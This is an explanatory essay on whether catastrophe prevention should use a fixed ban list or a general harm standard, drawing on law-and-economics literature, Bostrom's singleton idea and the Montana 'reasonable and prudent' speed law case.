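# Rules or Standards for Preventing Catastrophe: A Fixed List of Bans Against a General Harm Standard

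## Rules, standards and the idea of a ban list for catastrophes

A legislature that wants to stop dangerous conduct can specify the forbidden acts in advance, or it can forbid the danger in general terms and let courts or officials decide case by case which acts are covered. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. The choice between them arises in traffic law, taxation and pollution control, and legal scholars have long argued about it.

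The same choice arises in preventing catastrophes, meaning events that kill a very large number of people worldwide, up to and including human extinction. Several writers have imagined an enforcer, a human or artificial body with the power to stop prohibited activities and no wider mandate. It could enforce a ban list, a closed list of named activities that leaves everything else allowed. Or it could enforce a general harm standard, a single open-ended prohibition on conduct that creates too great a risk of catastrophe.

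### What separates a rule from a standard

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, so that only the facts remain open. A standard leaves the judge or enforcer to decide what conduct it covers when a case arises. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard legal scholar Kaplow (1992) used a common example, comparing a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an "excessive speed". To apply the first, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. To apply the second, it must also decide whether that speed was too high for that road at that hour. Kaplow distinguished the two forms only by when their content is decided, because he wanted to compare the costs of writing and applying them.

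Few real laws are purely rules or purely standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats the difference as a matter of degree. A rule might list the hazardous substances that no one may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the courts to decide which those are. A law with a partial list, or with criteria for judging unlisted substances, falls between the two. One case in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) is an American banking policy of 1976 that combined both forms. The federal official who licenses national banks capped any one person's holding at 10 percent of a new bank's stock and required at least $1 million in capital, both of which are rules. He also required the bank's officers to have a reputation for honesty and integrity, which is a standard. In 1980 his office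 rewrote the policy and replaced the figures with phrases such as "sufficient" capital, which made it more like a standard.

How much a law works like a rule depends on more than its wording. A vague law can guide people as well as a precise one if the practice behind it is settled and public. In Kaplow's example, everyone knows the courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. The ban on "hazardous substances" then works almost exactly like a list, because companies can look up the answer before they act.

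### Timing and detail

How many distinctions a law draws is a separate question from when it gets its content, though people often confuse the two. Kaplow argues that standards draw fewer distinctions in practice than lawyers tend to suppose, because no one will spend the time and money needed to weigh everything a standard lets a judge consider. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, the parties will not commission many expert studies, and the judge will not spend unlimited time on the file. Tax codes and many safety regulations, meanwhile, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked, for example, how much tax a person ought to pay.

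Diver's article contains the clearest worked example. He imagines a lawmaker who wants commercial pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The lawmaker could write that aim into law in three versions:

- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- No one may fly a commercial aircraft who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
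- No one may fly a commercial aircraft who falls into any category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

The age limit and the tables are both rules, since the lawmaker has done all the deciding before any pilot comes up for review. They differ enormously in detail. The "unreasonable risk" version is a standard, and its text gives no hint of how much detail an examiner will go into when applying it. Crossing the two questions gives four possibilities, of which Diver's three texts cover the whole range:

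| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers decide beforehand | The age limit of 60 | The tables of measurements |
| An examiner decides case by case | "Unreasonable risk", after a glance at the pilot's age and general appearance | "Unreasonable risk", after full medical and simulator tests |

Suppose one pilot is 62 and in excellent health, and another is 48 with a heart condition that could disable him in the air. The age limit gets both wrong. It is over-inclusive, meaning it covers conduct its purpose would permit, because the healthy 62-year-old has to stop flying. It is also under-inclusive, meaning it fails to cover conduct its purpose would condemn, because the 48-year-old keeps his licence. Well-made tables get both right because they account for heart conditions. An examiner who applies the "unreasonable risk" standard in ten minutes may well ground the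 older man for his grey hair and pass the younger one. The standard's wording matches the lawmaker's purpose almost exactly, but he would then make the same two mistakes as the age limit. Diver describes the trade as one between errors of misspecification, which lawmakers commit when they draw a line in the wrong place, and errors of misapplication, which officials commit when they misread a vague text.

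Diver judges each version by three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a meaning that everyone concerned shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its purpose calls for. He finds no version that scores well on all three. The tables are congruent but very hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to define which pilots qualify. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, and one for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to the standard, such as physical condition and mental alertness, helps little unless the lawmaker also specifies what each factor means and how much it weighs, which makes the standard more like the tables.

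The example is based on a real rule. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, adopted the age limit of 60 in 1959 while conceding that its data did not show any particular age to be the dangerous one. The pilots' union sued and lost, then lobbied Congress for a decade until Congress ordered a medical study. The study panel reviewed many medical tests and flight simulations and found none that predicted a pilot's loss of function well enough to replace age. In 1983, Diver thought the balance was close but favored keeping the limit.

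So air safety regulators could not have written the detailed rule, which looks best on paper. Detail improves a rule only where lawmakers know which features separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones. The regulators had a long record of flights and accidents to learn from and still fell back on an age limit. Lawmakers have much less evidence about events that have never happened, which counts against fine-grained lists of bans for catastrophes. It also counts against standards, though people notice this less often, because the official who applies a standard knows no more than the lawmaker did unless new evidence has emerged in the meantime.

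### An enforcer with one task

The idea of a body that prevents catastrophes and does little else owes much to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every participant would prefer to avoid. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not govern much. A machine could stay almost undetectable in daily life and act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, including security.

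Fourteen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave a reason why the world might need one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed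 them too. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom moves from the hypothesis to an enforcer by arguing that milder measures would fail. He finds it plausible that no punishment would deter more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and if each could destroy a city, the threat of prison would protect few cities. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the recipe, and confiscation would fail because materials such as glass and metal are everywhere. The remaining option is to police people closely enough to catch them while they are still preparing. Bostrom sketches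 an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He notes that its success depends on whether observers can distinguish the preparations from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Other black balls tempt states rather than individuals, for example by giving a decisive advantage to the side that strikes first, and he thinks those require effective global governance.

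Power on that scale is the reason to keep the mandate narrow. If a state turns bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. None of this is possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom raises the same worry about surveillance in his 2019 paper, since it could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. He insists that his argument supports only the ability to suppress, very reliably, acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and the ability to settle international disputes where failure would mean devastation, not a body that makes states cooperate on everything else. Others hope that a narrow mandate would also be easier to agree on. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward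 a great future* proposes a superhuman AI that would do little beyond keeping world peace, partly in the expectation that rival powers would accept it because its role is so limited.

A narrow mandate does not make the enforcer weak, however. Any body able to find the one person in a million will see a good deal of what everyone else does, and a singleton by definition has the strength to take control of taxation and territory if it chooses. Only its design and the text of its mandate hold such a body to its task. Bostrom suggests, for instance, a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission. He describes the target as acts that nearly everyone condemns, which leaves open how a law should name them. The mandate could be narrow because it lists a handful of acts, or because it sets the threshold of harm very high.

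### Two sample laws

Two short texts, invented for the purpose of comparison, put these alternatives side by side. The sample list is a ban list:

> No one may (1) detonate a nuclear explosive, (2) possess a pathogen named in Annex A, or (3) produce a chemical named in Annex B.

The sample standard is a general harm standard:

> No one may create an unreasonable risk of killing more than a million people.

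Neither text is a pure example of its type. The standard includes a fixed figure of a million, and that figure is low compared with Bostrom's threshold, which today would mean more than a billion deaths. The two annexes could be as short as Diver's age limit or as elaborate as his tables, with separate entries for quantities and types of laboratory, and the list would still be a rule.

With the sample list, a laboratory director can check Annex A before ordering a sample, and an enforcer who finds a listed pathogen in the freezer has nothing to interpret. But the list bans a team from keeping an Annex A virus to develop a vaccine, and it does not stop someone from engineering a deadlier virus that is not in any annex. The sample standard covers the engineered virus as soon as it exists, and it can allow the vaccine work if the team's precautions are good, but only by leaving the hard judgment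 to the enforcer. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten thousand chance of releasing something that would kill 20 million people, or 2,000 deaths on average, but might also lead to a treatment that saves more lives than that. The director cannot tell from the standard's text whether she may go ahead, and two conscientious enforcers could give her opposite answers.

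## What it costs to settle the law in advance or case by case

Deciding whether the laboratory director's experiment is too dangerous costs money. Under the sample list, lawmakers pay once, when they hire scientists to draw up the annexes. Under the sample standard, each director pays a lawyer and a risk analyst to predict what the enforcer would conclude, and the enforcer pays for an investigation whenever a case arises. Economists of law compare the two forms by adding up these costs.

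*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974), an early attempt to weigh these costs, treats precision as a matter of degree. Extra detail costs more to draft and agree on, but it saves on lawsuits and gives people clearer guidance, so lawmakers should keep adding it until the next distinction costs more than it saves. Kaplow also added up costs, but he separated when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is, which let him examine the cost of timing alone.

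### Kaplow's model

Kaplow divides the life of a law into three stages. First, lawmakers write it as a rule or a standard. Next, people considering an act it might cover decide whether to get legal advice and how to act. Finally, if an act causes harm, an adjudicator applies the law to it.

A rule costs more at the writing stage, because lawmakers have to do their research before any case has come up. A standard costs more later. A lawyer can look up a rule but has to predict how a court will apply a standard, and the court has to work out what the law requires as well as what happened. Five quantities describe the trade, shown here with invented figures:

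| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard | $10 million |
| n | Number of people who act while the law is in force | 1,000 |
| c | Extra cost of advice, per person, under a standard | $5,000 |
| e | Extra cost of judging one case under a standard | $200,000 |
| p | Chance that an act causes harm and so leads to a case | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose everyone takes advice under either form, and no court's ruling binds later courts. The rule is then the more expensive form when

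k > nc + npe

Lawmakers pay k, the cost of writing a rule, once. A standard adds nc in advice costs for everyone who acts, and npe for judging the np cases expected. In the example, the extra advice costs 1,000 × $5,000, or $5 million, and the one expected case adds $200,000. The standard is cheaper because these extra costs total $5.2 million, well below the $10 million for writing a rule. With 2,000 people, the extra costs double to $10.4 million and the rule is cheaper. The costs are equal at about 1,920 people. Nearly all the standard's extra cost in this example comes from advice, because harm is rare and courts hear few cases.

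Kaplow also considers people who don't take advice. If nobody would under either form, people act on the same guess about the law whichever form lawmakers choose. The advice term drops out, and the rule costs more whenever k exceeds npe. With the same figures that is $10 million against $200,000, and writing a rule would pay only if at least one act in twenty ended in harm. (People who guess at the law may well cause harm more often, which raises p, but probably not fiftyfold.)

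Rules do best in his remaining case. Looking up a rule is cheap, so people may consult a rule but only guess at a standard. A rule then changes what they do as well as what they spend, and the gain from better precautions counts in its favour. If the rule in the example prevented a single accident costing $20 million, that would cover the cost of writing it and leave $10 million for the advice and the extra precautions. Real populations include people who consult nothing, people who consult only rules and people who consult both, so whether a rule or a standard is better depends on how many there are of each.

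Precedent shifts the balance back towards standards. Once a court has ruled that some kind of conduct is too dangerous, later actors can look up the ruling, which works much like a rule. Suppose the 2,000 people in the larger example act one after another, and one judgment settles the matter for everyone who follows. On average, only about 865 of them act before or at the first case, so the standard's extra cost falls from $10.4 million to roughly $4.5 million, less than half the cost of writing a rule. In effect, lawmakers have put off the research until an accident makes it worth doing.

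Kaplow concludes that how often the conduct occurs matters most. Millions of people face the same income tax questions every year, so it makes sense to answer them once, in a code. A standard is better suited to rare and varied conduct, such as the accidents that negligence law covers. Most of those accidents will never happen in quite the same way again, so a lawmaker who tried to write a rule for each would waste most of the effort.

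Conduct that could kill a million people looks rare and varied, at least for now. Few laboratories can engineer a deadlier virus, and each project will differ from the last. Kaplow's model, taken at face value, therefore favours the sample standard for most of what the annexes would otherwise have to cover. Possession of well-known pathogens might be an exception, because many laboratories face the same legal question about the same organisms.

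The American law professor Eric Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, doubted that lawmakers could use the model. To choose a form, a legislature has to estimate the cost of writing a rule, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident when people know the law and when they don't, among other things. Hearings thorough enough to supply these estimates would also show the legislature what the law should require, so it might as well write the rule. If the hearings are narrower, the legislature has to decide how much to spend on them, which raises the same kind of question again, and so on without end. He also found that the model bears little resemblance to what lawmakers do, since legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes and customs, and courts draw a rule from past cases when the cases agree.

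He did not think the regress was a decisive objection to economic analysis, and it is a weaker one where the needed facts are easy to get. A government can count the laboratories able to engineer viruses far more easily than it can learn which of their experiments are dangerous. Knowing that number, n, helps it choose between a rule and a standard but doesn't settle what to write in Annex A. The chance of harm, p, is harder to estimate because there is no record of engineered pandemics to work from, and a legislature that guesses one in a thousand could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

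### Paying to judge before the harm

In Kaplow's formula, judging costs are low because an adjudicator looks only at acts that have already caused harm. That makes no sense for catastrophes, because the judgment would come after a million people had died. Such a law can still work if fear of a later judgment makes people take care, which is how negligence law mostly works.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard economist Shavell (1984) set out when the threat of liability is enough and when the state should control the activity directly. The choice depends on four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them for it, and what each system costs to run. An earlier working-paper version (Shavell, 1983) concludes that activities with significant hazards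 to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

Inability to pay is the most serious of these for catastrophes. Take the experiment from the first section, which has a one in ten thousand chance of killing 20 million people. If a life is worth $10 million, a round number close to the values American agencies use, the deaths would cost $200 trillion and the expected loss is $20 billion. Suppose the company running the experiment owns $100 million in assets. It can lose no more than that, so even if it were certain to be sued after the disaster, its own expected loss would be $10,000. A company that cared only about money would spend at most $10,000 on precautions against an expected loss of $20 billion. It would spend even less if the release might not be traced to it.

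Richard Posner, an American judge and Eric Posner's father, generalised the point in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (Posner, 2010). He argued that control in advance is "strongly indicated" when an activity can cause catastrophic injury, even if the threat of punishment nearly always works. He supposed that lawsuits prevent 99 percent of building collapses while criminal penalties prevent only 10 percent of drug offences. The few remaining collapses could still cost society more than all the remaining drug offences, and if they cost more than a building code, the code is worth having. He added that the graver the injury, the less likely the person responsible is to be able to pay for it, which weakens the deterrent. Acting early also makes lighter penalties sufficient, because the right fine for creating a risk is normally smaller than the right fine for causing the injury,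 and a company is more likely to be able to pay it.

This argument supports acting early but does not by itself favour a rule. Richard Posner calls the link between advance control and rules a loose one, as drug law illustrates. The ban on selling illegal drugs is a flat rule, but governments enforce it almost entirely by punishing people afterwards. Legal medicines are tested case by case for safety and efficacy before anyone may sell them. An enforcer can likewise apply the sample standard before harm occurs, by examining an experiment before it starts. Estimating the risk is a separate problem, and the cost of examination depends on how many experiments the enforcer must examine.

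Kaplow's formula can cover this with one change, though the change and the arithmetic below are not his. If the enforcer reviews every act in advance, harmless acts are reviewed along with harmful ones, so p drops out of the judging term and npe becomes ne. In the example, that term rises from $200,000 to 1,000 × $200,000, or $200 million. With the advice bill, the standard's extra cost reaches $205 million, which makes the rule about twenty times cheaper. The two forms now break even at about 48 actors instead of about 1,920.

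The enforcer could save money by reviewing only some acts. If it reviews a share r of them, the standard is cheaper when nc + rne is less than k. The advice costs $5 million, which leaves $5 million for reviews, enough for 25. So the standard stays cheaper only if the enforcer reviews fewer than 2.5 percent of acts. To cover all 1,000 acts within the same budget, each review could cost only $5,000 more than checking a list. That might pay an expert for a few days, but estimating the chance that a new virus escapes and spreads will take longer.

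These figures depend on several assumptions. Enforcers have to inspect laboratories under either form, and e counts only the difference between the two, so it excludes the cost of opening the freezer and identifying what is inside. That difference may be larger before an act than after it, because a court judging an accident already knows that the accident happened. The cost of the rule is also uncertain, since an annex that scientists must revise every year costs more than one they write once. If k were $50 million over the law's lifetime, the enforcer could review 22.5 percent of acts before the standard became more expensive than the rule.

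Repetition helps more than any of these. If the 1,000 experiments fall into 20 kinds and a ruling on one settles the others like it, the enforcer needs 20 full reviews, or 2 percent of acts, which is just within the limit. Drug approval works in roughly this way, since a company can sell millions of doses after a regulator reviews its tests and approves the drug. Richard Posner points out that a similar system for surgery, in which doctors sought approval for every procedure, would be infeasible. One ruling can settle many experiments only if they are alike, and Kaplow's case for a standard was strongest where conduct varies. That variety makes advance review expensive, just as it makes a rule expensive to write.

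If the enforcer reviews only a few acts, the catastrophic one has to be among them. Random selection is inadequate because an enforcer who reviews 2.5 percent of experiments at random will miss a given dangerous one 97.5 percent of the time. The enforcer needs a sign of danger that is easy to check, such as the type of organism or the quantity of material, and a requirement to report anything that shows it. Lawmakers would have to settle those signs in advance, so the standard would need a small rule to select acts for review.

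Permits also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Richard Posner warns that compliance costs can soar when people need a licence before acting, and that officials who can grant valuable permits attract bribes. Permits also cause delay. If a vaccine project waits six months for clearance, e does not include the harm to people who fall ill in the meantime.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulation by an authority that knows too little about the risk with liability that some injurers escape or cannot pay. It shows that either can be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than relying on one. For risks on the scale of a million deaths, though, liability adds little, because no one could pay for more than a small share of the harm. It might still encourage care against the small accidents that sometimes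 precede large ones.

### When the two forms reach different answers

These comparisons all rest on Kaplow's simplifying assumption that a rule and a standard end up with the same content. A lawmaker who bans driving above 55 and a court that judges "excessive speed" would settle on the same limit, and only the expense of reaching it would differ. The assumption is useful because it separates the cost of settling the law in advance or case by case from the quality of the law. It is reasonable for many ordinary laws, where a slightly wrong answer does limited damage.

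For catastrophes, a small difference in the law's content can outweigh every cost in the model. At $10 million per life, killing a million people costs $10 trillion. If one form of law lowered the probability of such an event by just one in a million more than the other did, the difference would be worth $10 million, which is k, the entire cost of writing the rule in the example. Even reviewing all 1,000 experiments, which costs $195 million more than the list, would be worth it if it lowered the probability of a million deaths by about one in 50,000 more than the list does.

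Nobody can measure differences in risk that small. The calculation still suggests that lawmakers should not rely on the cost model alone, and should ask whether a rule or a standard would sort dangerous acts from safe ones more accurately. The model remains useful for working out what an enforcer with a fixed budget can do, since an enforcer that can carry out 25 reviews a year is a very different institution from one that can carry out 1,000.

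Accuracy depends partly on the research behind each decision. Lawmakers can spread the cost of a $10 million study over everyone the rule will cover, whereas a reviewer with $200,000 for one experiment cannot commission a comparable study. When many people want to do the same dangerous thing, a rule should therefore rest on better evidence than a reviewer's decision. But the reviewer has the advantage of seeing the actual experiment and deciding later. Richard Posner considers it a serious problem that rules exclude factors nobody knew were significant when the rules were written. This matters most in fields that change quickly, where a careful study may be out of date before the rule takes effect.

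Wrongly banning an experiment can do harm, as can wrongly allowing one. If a list bans vaccine research that would have prevented thousands of deaths, the comparison should include those deaths. A review that wrongly clears one experiment in a thousand may be better or worse than a list that wrongly bans fifty harmless ones, depending on what those fifty would have produced.

### What the regulated parties know

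The model leaves out what an enforcer might learn from watching people before deciding. Kaplow treats the costs of complying with a law as public information that anyone can pay to obtain. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, instead assume that each regulated party knows its own compliance costs and that the regulator has only an estimate.

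One example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but some banks can raise it cheaply and others cannot, and the regulator has to set the same requirement for all of them. With a rule, the regulator estimates the right requirement and sets it before the banks act. With a standard such as "take due care", the banks choose a level of capital first, and the regulator announces what due care means after seeing their choices. Banks that guessed too low must then pay to adjust, while those that guessed too high have spent money unnecessarily.

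A standard can do better than a rule when there are many small banks. In one worked case, high capital at a bank is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs 0.1 for a low-cost bank and 1 for a high-cost bank, and changing course later costs 0.05. The regulator doesn't know what share of banks are low-cost, so it treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The average cost is then 0.55, just above the benefit, so its best rule is to demand nothing, for a gain of zero. Under a standard, the low-cost banks raise capital straight away, since each takes its own low cost as a sign that others have low costs too. The high-cost banks wait. The regulator then demands high capital from every bank if more than 55 percent have already raised it. The expected gain is 0.076 per bank after subtracting the cost of wrong guesses. With a narrower range of likely shares, the gain drops to 0.046 because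 the regulator has less to learn.

This can fail in two ways. First, if changing course costs a low-cost bank more than complying would, all the banks make the same initial choice, the regulator learns nothing, and a rule does at least as well. Second, a bank may be large enough to influence the requirement. A small bank is not, so it has no reason to misrepresent its costs. A single large bank knows that its own choice will determine what the regulator demands, and Kotowski and colleagues show that in their basic model it never reveals its true cost. If adjustment is expensive, the bank keeps its capital low, expecting that the regulator won't find it worthwhile to force a change so late, so the regulator would do better to announce a rule before the bank chooses. At intermediate adjustment costs, a standard can still do better than a rule, since a bank that starts with high capital and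 finds it too expensive can reduce it.

Large actors could steer a general harm standard in the same way. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a plant and only then asks whether the plant creates an unreasonable risk. The enforcer must weigh the danger against the loss of a finished plant and thousands of jobs, and the word "unreasonable" allows it to consider both. If the plant's main process had been on a list of bans from the start, the company would have had no reason to build the plant. States are even larger actors, and they run the biggest weapons programmes.

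How far the result applies elsewhere depends on the size of the risk. In the model, the public benefit of compliance lies between the costs of the two types of bank, so the regulator wants only some banks to comply and needs to know their costs to tell which. If an activity is so dangerous that stopping it is worthwhile at any plausible cost, such as releasing a virus that would kill a billion people, the enforcer doesn't need this information, and the standard loses the advantage it had with small banks. The model fits better where the danger is modest and the activity valuable, as with the vaccine laboratory, whose director knows better than anyone what it would cost to work more safely.

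For catastrophes, the more troubling private information is probably about the risk itself. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the public benefit of compliance, and they concede that this may be a "formidable requirement" even for banks. A laboratory may know how often its seals fail, or have private results on how a virus spreads, that the enforcer lacks. A director who expects a case-by-case review then has reason to present only the reassuring figures. A director under a fixed list has less to gain from doing so, because whether the list applies depends only on what the laboratory stores, but she can still lobby the people who write Annex A. The paper describes rules as immune to strategic posturing, but in its model the regulator always serves the public interest and the large bank cannot lobby lawmakers beforehand.

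## Predictability for those who must obey

A ban list mainly helps the people it binds by letting them check an act against the text beforehand, as the laboratory director can with Annex A. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats this advance knowledge as the basic difference between rules and standards, though he notes that even under a rule people may need good legal advice to get it.

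Kaplow's model includes the price of legal advice but assumes that advice removes any doubt about what the law requires. Under a general harm standard, a director may pay for the best lawyers and still be unsure what she is allowed to do. She then has to choose how much legal risk to run, and her choice affects everyone else's safety as well as her own budget.

### Fair notice

Criminal lawyers believe the state owes its citizens advance knowledge of the law. Their basic principle is that courts may not punish anyone without prior law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) forbids convicting people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) repeats the ban, with an exception for acts that nations generally already recognised as criminal. That exception would probably cover someone who released a plague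 on purpose. It would be much less useful for prosecuting a scientist who ran an experiment in good faith and whom an enforcer later judged reckless.

A vague law formally satisfies the ban on retroactive punishment because lawmakers passed it before anyone acted, but a court decides what it means afterwards. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American judges can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court objected that vague laws can trap innocent people and leave police officers, judges and juries to make policy one case at a time. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it said that guiding the police was a more important concern than giving the public notice. That concern is relevant to how far an enforcer could abuse a vague mandate.

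### Montana's speed law

Montana had a real law like Kaplow's ban on "excessive speed." When Congress repealed the national speed limit in late 1995, the state went back to an older law, known as the "reasonable and prudent" law, that set no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions, taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

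At about 8 a.m. on a Sunday in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro with good tyres, on a dry road in daylight with almost no traffic. He was 50, drove about 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with no shoulders that ran over hills and around curves, but he gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

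The Montana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) reproduces part of the oral argument. The state's Attorney General could not name a reasonable speed for that stretch of road either, and he confirmed that about 190 officers patrolled the state without specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal. One judge then asked how fast a driver could safely assume he was allowed to go in a new car, on a dry road, on a clear day with light traffic. The Attorney General said it depended, and eventually conceded, "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance".

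The court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. It said that the law listed factors without giving their weights, and that to apply them a driver would have to calculate sight distances and stopping distances, which is a job for highway engineers. At 85 miles per hour, for example, a car needs roughly 500 feet to stop on dry asphalt, allowing a second and a half for the driver to react. The officer had followed the Camaro at 249 to 374 feet without losing sight of it, so the view was clear for at least that far. Nobody had measured the distance that would determine whether Stanko could have stopped for a cow beyond the next rise.

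One dissenting judge replied that the provision had been in force since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for 43 years. A national numerical speed limit had applied for about 21 of those years, which weakens this argument. Still, drivers could be fairly sure that 50 on that road was legal and 140 was not, though the law was unclear about the speeds in between, where most fast drivers were.

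According to the Montana radio station 560 KMON, many people who received tickets went to court and argued that a good driver in a well-maintained car was being reasonable. The writer Walter Kirn, in an essay quoted in Reason's *I Can't Drive 65*, recalled that the vague law made him drive more thoughtfully than ever. When the legislature set a limit of 75 mph in 1999, he began treating it as a minimum, even at night and in the rain.

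The accident figures don't show whether his experience was typical. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* reported 215 highway deaths in Montana in 1995, 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998. The same law applied in 1996 and 1997, so its wording cannot explain the rise in deaths between those years. Tourists were also changing their holiday routes to drive fast through the state. The newspaper mentioned a Montana State University study that found no major correlation between rising speeds and either deaths or accidents per mile, but the person who cited it worked for a libertarian think tank that opposed speed limits.

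The judges left the laws against reckless and careless driving in place, and said the state could still punish people who lost control of their cars or endangered others. They objected only to punishing drivers for their speed alone without telling them which speed was illegal. The Montana Code Annotated now sets a numerical speed limit and also requires drivers to slow down when conditions call for it.

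The sample standard is worded like the law against reckless driving, because both forbid endangering people. But it would work more like the speed law, since an enforcer who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to stop people who, like Stanko, haven't yet hurt anyone. A director who asked which experiments she could be sure were legal would also hear that it depended. This would be less unfair if the enforcer began with an order to stop, because the order would give her notice. She would lose time and money but not her freedom, and American courts tolerate more vagueness where no criminal penalty is at stake.

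### Too much care or too little

Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, found that people who can't tell where the line is can either stay well away from it or risk crossing it. Calfee and Craswell (1985) set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

The model starts with an activity whose level of risk, x, can vary. A riskier process saves the laboratory an amount of money B(x) and imposes an average harm of L(x) on everyone else. The best level, x\*, is where a little more risk would add as much to the laboratory's savings as to the average harm to others.

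Suppose the law sets a clear limit on risk at x\*, and anyone who exceeds it must pay for all the resulting harm. A laboratory that cares only about money will choose exactly x\*, because taking less risk costs more and brings no legal benefit, while taking more makes it liable for all the harm.

Now suppose the laboratory knows only the odds of where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the chance that the line falls below x, which makes the laboratory liable. It therefore expects to end up with B(x) − F(x)L(x). To find out whether it would move away from x\*, Calfee and Craswell look at the sign of

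[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Here L′ is the extra harm from slightly more risk, and F′ is the extra chance of being liable. The first half of the expression is the incentive to be careless, which exists because the laboratory may escape liability and leave others to bear the harm. The second half is the incentive to be cautious, which exists because taking less risk lowers the laboratory's chance of having to pay. The laboratory takes too much risk if the result is positive and too little if it is negative.

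Widening the range of possible lines can weaken the second half, as an example with invented figures shows. A leak would cost $1 billion, which the laboratory can pay. With no special care, the chance of a leak is 20 in 1,000. Cutting it to 10 in 1,000 costs $5 million, to 5 in 1,000 costs $11.25 million, and to zero costs $20 million. The best level is 10 in 1,000. The director thinks the line is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, and chooses whatever is cheapest for the laboratory. Every range in the table is centred on 10, so widening it reduces F′(x\*) but leaves F(x\*), and therefore the first half, unchanged.

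| Where the line might be (chances in 1,000) | Risk the director chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 |
| Between 9 and 11 | 9 |
| Between 7 and 13 | 7.3 |
| Between 5 and 15 | 8.3 |
| Between 0 and 20 | 10 |
| Between 0 and 20, and no one traces half of all leaks | 13.3 |

A little uncertainty makes her more careful than she needs to be. As the range widens, each extra precaution does less to keep her out of court, so the excess caution disappears. If she also has an even chance of never being caught, she becomes careless. With a clear line at 10, she would stay at 10 even if half of all leaks went untraced, because crossing the line would still expose her to the full bill. She would ignore the line only if investigators traced fewer than about 27 percent of leaks.

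Calfee and Craswell add two qualifications. If courts award damages only for the harm beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, uncertainty can only make people less careful. If people dislike financial risk, they tend to be more cautious.

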